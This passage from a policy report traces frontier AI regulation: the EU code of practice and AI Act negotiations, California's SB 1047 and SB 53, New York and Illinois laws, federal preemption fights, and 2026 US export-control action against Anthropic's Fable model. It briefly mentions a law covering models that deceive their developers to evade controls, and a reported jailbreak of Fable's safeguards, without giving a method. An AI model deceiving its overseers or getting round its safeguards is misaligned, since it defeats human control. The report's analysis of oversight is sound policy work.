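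The AI Office published the final version of the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. Drafting had taken only about nine months, while EN 18286 took about four times as long. The code's drafters didn't need votes from national bodies, or tests precise enough for a harmonised standard. They could require a developer to justify its own method of assessing a risk, even where experts hadn't agreed on one.

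The code is still much more specific than the accord. For example, it requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the AI Act contains relatively little on malicious use of AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks.

Even so, companies need help to interpret the Code. In October 2026 the Commission's digital policy department, DG CNECT, published a legal analysis of just one commitment, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. If the executive who wants to launch a model also certifies that it is safe, nobody independent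 is checking the decision. The analysis finds that assurance most needs clarification and includes a detailed checklist for it.

### Who signed the Code and what they gained

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code, along with about 20 smaller companies. None of the leading Chinese developers had signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected strongly to the copyright rules.

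Dividing the code into chapters made partial agreement possible. If xAI had been required to sign all of the code or none of it, it might have refused because of copyright. Its partial signature also shows that the rules on catastrophic risk weren't necessarily the hardest part to accept.

Meta's decisions fit the common claim that agreement gets harder as a text gets closer to law. The company signed the 2023 pledges, the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord, none of which had legal force, but rejected the code of practice, which was backed by a statute. The code was also longer and more detailed, and it covered copyright, so legal force may not have been the only reason Meta rejected it.

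A company that refuses to sign the code must still follow the law. Meta still has to meet the Act's duties if it offers general-purpose models in the EU, and xAI still has to meet those on transparency and copyright. Signing mainly changes how a company shows that it complies. A signatory can point to the code, and the Commission will focus on whether the company follows it. A company that hasn't signed has to show that its own measures are adequate, for example by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information.

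This is a weaker benefit than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, but it can save a company legal work. The Commission can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets fines, which it has been able to impose on these developers since August 2026.

### Whether promises lead to laws or replace them

The history of safety frameworks is the strongest evidence that voluntary promises can lead to laws. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. The Seoul commitments then spread the idea to more companies, and the EU code and laws in California and New York later required some form of published framework. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, also describes the frameworks as a foundation for these rules.

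Lawmakers find it easier to require something that companies already do, because they can see roughly what it costs and those companies have less reason to object. Some may favour a law that makes their competitors do the same. Amodei tries to repeat this process in his November essay, which proposes legislation on risk assessment, auditing, embedded evaluators and the pace of AI development, and presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a first version.

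Amodei also argues that good practices spread without legislation. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This could work for practices that attract staff, but it gives a company little reason to adopt one that delays its most profitable product by a year.

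Opponents of regulation can also use a voluntary agreement as a reason not to legislate. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation the official response to a series of alarming safety failures. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) covers a report that the task force is meant in part to prevent excessive regulation.

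The administration hasn't ruled out legislation. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. The task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, which will cover control of AI models and accountability for them. The 120 days end in mid-February, shortly after the companies' January deadlines. If the audits have started badly by then, and people outside the companies know it, supporters of legislation will have a better argument.

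Whether the accord displaces a law depends on what Congress would have done without it. The filibuster and Trump's veto already made a strict federal law unlikely in 2026, so the accord probably did more good than harm at the federal level. But states can pass AI laws without Trump's consent. If companies persuade a state legislature that the accord makes its bill unnecessary, the state's residents could be left with a promise from the companies instead of a legal duty.

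A law that copies a voluntary practice may also leave out the most important part. California's requirement to publish a framework was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the law did not prevent this. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to help meet such legal requirements.

The EU code comes closer to preserving the promise. Its signatories, including Anthropic, agree to continue developing or offering a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company still sets its own criteria, but it has to justify them to the AI Office, and it can't remove the commitment by revising its own policy.

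## Legislation in Europe and the United States

Developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks or refuse to sign a code of practice, but they can't opt out of a statute, so they have more reason to fight over a bill than over a pledge. More people also have to approve a bill. The EU took just over three years to agree on the AI Act. California passed a law on catastrophic AI risks in September 2025, on its second attempt, after legislators had removed most of the duties that companies disliked in the first bill. The US Congress hasn't passed a comparable law.

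### The AI Act's route through three institutions

Most EU laws start with a proposal from the European Commission. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then each decide what they would change. Negotiators from the three institutions meet in private talks, known as trilogues, to agree on one text, which the Parliament and the Council must both approve.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
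| December 2022 | The Council agrees on its position |
| June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position by 499 votes to 28 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal |
| February 2024 | Ambassadors from all 27 countries endorse the text |
| March 2024 | The Parliament approves it by 523 votes to 46 |
| May 2024 | The Council gives final approval |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |

The final votes were lopsided because the hard bargaining had already happened in the trilogues. The trilogues lasted about six months, much less than the 20 months the Council took to settle its position or the 26 months the Parliament took.

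The Commission's proposal classified AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses and set requirements for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. This worked for software built to do one job, but a large language model can write cover letters or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know which a customer intends. According to European Parliament Research, the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later, through their changes to the proposal. OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before the Council settled its position, and by the following summer few people thought the law could ignore such models.

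### How general-purpose models nearly broke the talks

By October 2023 the negotiators were moving towards a tiered system, with some duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing it. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models, and developers to follow codes of conduct, with no fines at first. The Parliament's representatives cut one meeting short in protest.

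France and Germany had companies to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both companies were trying to catch up with much larger American developers, and both argued against the rules. There was also a reasonable argument for the three governments' position, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. The Parliament's side replied that a small business building on someone else's model can't inspect its training data or fix its faults. If the law regulated only uses, that business would be responsible for problems that only the developer could find.

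The three countries needed only one more government to block the Act. A law can be stopped in the Council if at least four countries representing more than 35% of the EU's population vote against it, and these three have about 47%. The Parliament's negotiators also had a veto, and they refused to accept a law that left the developers of the largest models with no binding duties.

The European elections due in June 2024 put pressure on everyone to agree, because a deal that slipped far into that year might have had to wait for a new Parliament. If the talks had failed, Europe would have had no AI Act, not even the parts that nearly every government wanted.

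The last round of talks took about 36 hours over three days in December. Much of it concerned police use of facial recognition, and governments won exceptions to a proposed ban. The negotiators kept the tiers for general-purpose models. Every developer has to document its model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation unless they pose systemic risk.

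The computing threshold for systemic risk, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, helped make this acceptable. In December 2023 it probably covered GPT-4 and very few other models, none of them European, so France could agree to strict duties that didn't yet apply to Mistral.

### What the negotiators left for later

The Act settled who has duties and who can impose fines, but left open much of what the duties involve. For example, a developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the text doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The negotiators left those questions to the code of practice, and later to harmonised standards.

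The compromise gave France, Germany and Italy the codes they had asked for. The Parliament got a legal duty behind the codes, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Writing the tests into the Act would have required the negotiators to agree in December 2023 on questions that researchers still disagree about.

This choice has had uneven results. The general-purpose chapter, which almost kept the Act from passing, began to apply on schedule in August 2025. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, even though they had been in the proposal from the start and caused less trouble in the last weeks of the talks. The difference arose mostly because the code's chairs could finish the work left to them without a vote, while the standards committee needed one. The last high-risk duties won't start until August 2028, more than seven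 years after the Commission proposed the Act.

### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. A California bill has to pass committees and floor votes in both the Senate and the Assembly before it reaches the governor. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but California's legislators hadn't done so for more than 40 years, so in practice the bill needed the governor's consent.

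The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

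Legislators had already softened the bill that summer, partly in response to Anthropic. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) lists the company's remaining complaints, which were that the state's Attorney General could still seek a court order before anyone was harmed, that the deadlines for reporting incidents were too short, and that the whistleblower protections were open to abuse. Anthropic still expected the burdens to be manageable if the state enforced the law sensibly. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill.

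Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

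*California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supported SB 1047, attributes the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying. Newsom's later decisions give this some support. The bill he signed in 2025 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and exempts companies with modest revenue from most of its duties, so it does even less to address his complaint about smaller models. It does fit his request for evidence, because he had appointed a group of experts to provide some. But the largest change was that the new bill required much less of companies.

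In 2024, Wiener made concessions mainly to companies, whose consent he didn't strictly need. The concessions didn't win over the governor, who could veto the bill on his own.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

The expert group that Newsom had commissioned to advise him published its report in June 2025. It recommended more transparency about safety practices, a system for reporting incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built SB 53 around these recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

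The table compares the two texts, SB 1047 as it reached the governor and California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations costing more than $100 million | Developers using over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
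| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a public report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
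| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Cloud companies | Must check customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No requirement |
| Changing the thresholds | A state agency, with a new board's approval | The legislature, with advice from a state department |
| Main penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then up to 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

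For a model that cost $500 million in computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and a far smaller share for the largest.

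The definition of an incident also changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. Suppose thieves copy the weights of an unreleased model and nobody is hurt. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the developer may not have to report it at all. SB 53 does require a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

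Legislators made some of the cuts late. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's successive drafts, includes a version that required annual independent audits from 2030, a requirement legislators deleted. A California Assembly committee analysis lists further changes: the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and companies no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they use internally. They send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts also let the Attorney General update the law's definitions, but the final version requires new legislation to change them.

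SB 53 made voluntary promises enforceable by the state. A large developer can face a penalty if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. But the company decides what the framework promises, which gives a cautious company a reason to keep the promises vague. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

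### Who changed sides

Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support and later fully endorsed SB 53, though it would have preferred a federal law (Anthropic, 2025). Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. OpenAI's reaction was also mild.

These companies may not have changed their minds about regulation. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that SB 53 mostly required them to publish safety policies and model reports that they already published, though inconsistently. Nearly all the leading developers except Meta had also signed the EU's code of practice, which required them to write similar documents, so by then a company that complied in Europe had little to gain from fighting the California bill.

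Trade associations were less supportive. The official analysis for the final vote, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), lists eight organisations against the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, and nearly 50 in favour, including several unions. It also quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and argued that publishing details of safeguards could help attackers. Part of the group's letter was out of date, as it criticised a $100 million cost threshold that isn't in the final text.

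The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none in May 2025. The Assembly then added the duty to publish a framework and passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 in September. Opposition grew as the bill required more of companies, even though it still required much less than SB 1047.

### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That autumn, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, in the San Francisco Public Press, suggested that New York's bill might have withstood industry lobbying better than California's.

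Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

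Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. It otherwise resembles them and takes effect on the same day as New York's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law sets rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Violations after the first carry penalties of up to $3 million, as in New York.

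Illinois also requires an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates to the person who reported. The law firm describes this channel as stronger than California's, but California's SB 53 already requires a channel with monthly updates, so the audits are the main advance. California had dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, and less than a year later Illinois enacted one starting in 2028.

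Auditors in Illinois will check whether a company follows its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). If a company promises to test whether its models can help with biological weapons and then skips the test before a rushed launch, the auditor should notice, but would have nothing to report if the company had never promised the test. Audits could still make a big difference to enforcement by showing enforcement staff where to look. California's Department of Justice, for example, planned for about eight staff to enforce SB 53, too few to examine every developer's internal records.

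SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none, according to *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits*. These votes are evidence against the claim that stricter rules are always harder to agree on. The bill added one duty to those already in laws passed by two large states, and developers were going to have most of the paperwork anyway. The same bill would probably have been much harder to pass in 2024.

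Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer is unlikely to write one safety framework for Illinois and another for Texas, so the laws can affect what companies do across the country. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as essentially a national framework.

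### How many state bills pass

According to *Mapping AI Policy*, US state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024. They enacted almost 150 of them, or about 12%.

Most of these bills do not address severe risks from frontier models. *Mapping AI Policy* sorts the harms that AI policy addresses into six groups, including misinformation, biased decisions, privacy and security threats. Nearly every state has now banned sexual deepfakes made without consent, and more than half have restricted deceptive AI-generated material in election campaigns. Agreement is easier on these subjects because the victims are obvious and few companies want to defend these practices.

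According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois is the third state with a comprehensive law on frontier AI. The other two laws, California's and New York's, date from 2025. If both are among the almost 150 AI laws from that year, they make up a little over 1% of them.

The 12% figure doesn't measure how hard it is for legislators to agree. They introduce some bills to make a point, several members may propose nearly the same text, and some bills carry over to another year. But counting enacted laws overstates success when a legislature later backs away from one. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems in May 2024, with a duty of reasonable care like the one in SB 1047, and then postponed it until at least June 2026.

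### Congress and preemption

Federal preemption is the most serious threat to these state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version instead used federal broadband money to pressure states. Budget bills of this kind can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so opponents couldn't block the provision with a filibuster. But enough Republicans objected to defeat it, some because they wanted to keep their own states' laws on children's safety or on copying artists' voices. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

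Fewer senators opposed preemption than that vote suggests. Once the provision was clearly going to fail, even its leading supporter, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Supporters tried to add preemption to a defence bill later that year and failed again. President Trump then turned to executive action. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them. Congress can override state laws, but only by passing a statute.

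In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours, and that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

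Seven weeks later Obernolte offered a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its first cosponsors. It focuses on the most advanced models and would set national rules on audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its sponsors want uniform standards so that companies don't face differing state laws, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

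| Date | Proposal | What states would lose | What the public would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House moratorium | Power to enforce most AI laws for ten years | No federal safety rules |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Laws on AI development for three years | Audits twice a year |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Room for rules that differ from national standards | Audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk |

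Supporters of preemption have had to offer more each time, probably in part because of SB 53 and the state laws that followed it. A company facing three state laws, and perhaps a dozen more, has something to gain from a single federal one, so its allies in Congress have reason to make concessions to get it.

By early December 2026 Congress hadn't passed any of these proposals. If both houses don't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard is possible. A deal would still need votes from some Republican senators and the president's signature. The president wants to preempt state laws and many Democrats want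 stronger safety rules, so the two sides could agree to both, but either may prefer to wait for a better deal.

### The strictest proposal

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further than any of the state laws. It would outlaw superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people) and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

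Agreement would be hardest to reach on the list of precursors. A ban that begins only once a system is superintelligent could come too late, so the bill has to identify warning signs in weaker systems. But if the list is too broad, it covers products that people already use. The magazine Reason made that objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill would also need the president's signature, which it has almost no chance of getting. His administration has spent a year trying to limit state regulation.

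In November Casar said a narrower measure was a priority for the next Congress: a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Wiener also narrowed his proposal after SB 1047 was vetoed, though Casar's narrower measure would still be a ban. Recursive self-improvement will also be hard to define, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading developers. Legislators would have to decide how much human involvement is enough to keep the use of such tools legal.

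### How much the statutes can change

The main advantage of a statute is that it binds companies that wouldn't volunteer. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, and xAI signed only part of it, but both have to meet California's requirements for large developers. A statute can also protect employees who report dangers, which a company can't credibly promise to do by itself. A developer that lies about its safety practices now risks a penalty as well as damage to its reputation.

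SB 53 has gaps in who it covers. Its main duties depend on revenue, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train a frontier model without having to publish a framework. It would still have to report critical incidents, and to publish basic information when it released the model, though it might not do so for years.

The larger weakness is that none of the three state laws limits how dangerous a model may be; they only require a company to describe its own limits and keep to them. The EU's Act is stronger as written. Its duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever a company has promised, and a fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. To reach agreement, EU lawmakers left open how much risk reduction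 is enough, while lawmakers in California let companies decide.

### Whether to pass a narrow law first

Supporters of a narrow law see it as a way to gather evidence for a stronger one. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. From January 2027 California must publish yearly summaries of critical incidents and whistleblower reports, and a state department must advise each year on whether the law still covers the right companies. Legislators who want to add a duty later will then have more evidence than they had in 2024.

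Critics reply that the weaker law can take the place of the stronger one. The San Francisco Public Press reports complaints that California's compromises left loopholes in the state's ability to police AI safety. The evidence may also be misleading, because SB 53 defines most critical incidents by death, injury or enormous damage. The first annual summary could be almost empty even if companies had several serious near misses, and opponents of further regulation could then cite it as proof that there is no problem.

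The disagreement over whether to seek a narrow law or a strict one first is about how much a narrow law would change the chance of passing a strict one later. Suppose a strict law is worth 10 points, a narrow one is worth 3, and there are two legislative sessions. A strict bill has a 20% chance in each session, so trying it twice gives a 36% chance of passing it, worth 3.6 points on average. A narrow bill has an 80% chance in the first session. If it passes, supporters try to replace it with the strict law in the second session, with probability p of success. If it fails, they try the strict bill at the original 20%. This plan is worth 2.8 + 5.6p points on average, which exceeds 3.6 if p is above about 14%. Starting with the narrow bill is therefore better unless passing it cuts the chance of a strict law from 20% to below that level.

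If the narrow law is worth only 1 point, passing it first is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a strict law from 20% to more than 33%. People who think SB 53 merely copied what companies were already doing should therefore worry much more about its effect on later bills than people who value its whistleblower and reporting rules.

The evidence on that effect is mixed. Illinois legislators used California's SB 53 as a base and added audits. In New York, the California law limited what passed, because Governor Hochul could point to it when she wanted a weaker version of a bill that her legislature had already passed. Both states' governors are Democrats, and much the same companies lobbied them. One difference is that Illinois sought one addition to the California model, while New York had to defend a different and stricter design.

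The narrow law was the right choice in California because Governor Newsom had already vetoed a stricter bill, and the realistic alternative was no law. But supporters conceded too much on incident reports. Requiring companies to tell the state confidentially about stolen model weights would have burdened them little and made the evidence more useful. A single addition of this kind worked in Illinois.

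The case for a narrow law is weaker in Congress than in a state legislature. Other states can go further than a narrow state law, but a narrow federal law with preemption could cancel Illinois's audits before the first one takes place. Anyone judging a federal bill on safety grounds should compare it with the strongest state law it would displace and with what states might add while it is in force. The FRONTIER Act's audits could compare well if auditors get enough access and states can still act on risks the bill doesn't cover. The 2025 moratorium clearly compared badly, because it offered no safety rules in return for blocking state laws.

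## Action by regulators and the executive

The US Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier AI, but federal agencies can act under laws it passed long ago. A legislature gives an agency a general power, such as controlling exports that could threaten national security, and the agency decides later how to use it. Most of the bargaining happens when the legislature passes the law, often before the regulated product exists. A single official or a small commission can then act without anyone else's consent.

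Agency action also changes the default outcome. A bill's opponents win if nothing happens, but opponents of an agency's order have to persuade the agency or a court to undo it, and they usually have to obey it in the meantime.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Officials had argued for weeks over how strict and how mandatory the testing programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The final order gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft reported by the Miami Herald.

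The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models are "covered". The director decides based on classified tests of hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens might not be covered. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other partners get access, and help officials choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order says that its section on this process does not authorise mandatory licensing.

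That disclaimer only stops officials from using this section of the order as a basis for licensing. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law, such as the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about a week after the order. Fable has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter that directed it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

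*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the likely legal tool, an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, and the Commerce Department doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but no government had previously used US export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

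Several departments had to agree on the wording of the voluntary executive order, and they weakened it in the process. Ten days later, one department sent a letter that cut off users' access to a model, so the stricter action needed less agreement.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a senior official about the company's response. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave it only verbal evidence.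 As the company understood it, the tester had asked Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it, which revealed a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find.

Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, because Commerce didn't publish its evidence. Even a short public hearing would have forced each side to answer the other.

### Whether using a model is an export

Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and the letter's legal basis was weak. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia and China, although the ban covered all foreigners. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

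US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave a French engineer a copy of Fable's weights, that would probably count as an export to France. But an ordinary user in Paris receives only Fable's answers, not its weights. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover it.

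Commerce could argue that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, which is known as distillation. This argument is unconvincing, according to the Harvard Law Review, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners exclude compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes recover the original code from them.

Legion Legaltech, a company affected by the ban, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and courts usually decline to rule on an order that is no longer in effect. The government may therefore be able to send another such letter without having had to defend the first.

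### The return of the models and the limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day, 19 days after the letter. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic first agreed to security commitments.

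Anthropic promised to let federal officials test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). These changes could outlast the dispute. A common scale would have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether a jailbreak was trivial or grave.

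On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. OpenAI released it on those terms the following day. RANE (2026) quotes the company's view that this process shouldn't "become the long-term default". After tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

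### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a "de facto" licensing system. He made the argument in August in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and again in October in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. Companies have a reason to comply because they know what happened to Anthropic.

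The administration denies this. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (*Scoop*, 2026). The official pointed to the disclaimer in the June order.

The denial accurately describes the order, since OpenAI would have broken no law by launching GPT-5.6 without approval. But Sacks's own account of the Fable dispute supports Conner. He says that officials made a request, Anthropic refused, and Commerce issued a binding order. If refusing a voluntary request can lead to a binding order, the system works much like a compulsory one.

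The evidence so far covers only two companies, which may have cooperated for different reasons. OpenAI began working with officials on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic withdrew its models, according to Axios, so fear of a similar letter can't explain everything it did.

Critics on the right make much the same argument. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, considers the arrangement worse than formal licensing because companies have almost no way to dispute a decision. With a formal licence, an applicant can read the criteria, get reasons for a refusal and appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House showed its draft framework to a group of companies on 4 August but didn't plan to publish it. In early November the White House was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Conner's open questions include which models the framework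 covers and whether companies may share those models with other governments. The second question matters for safety because the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

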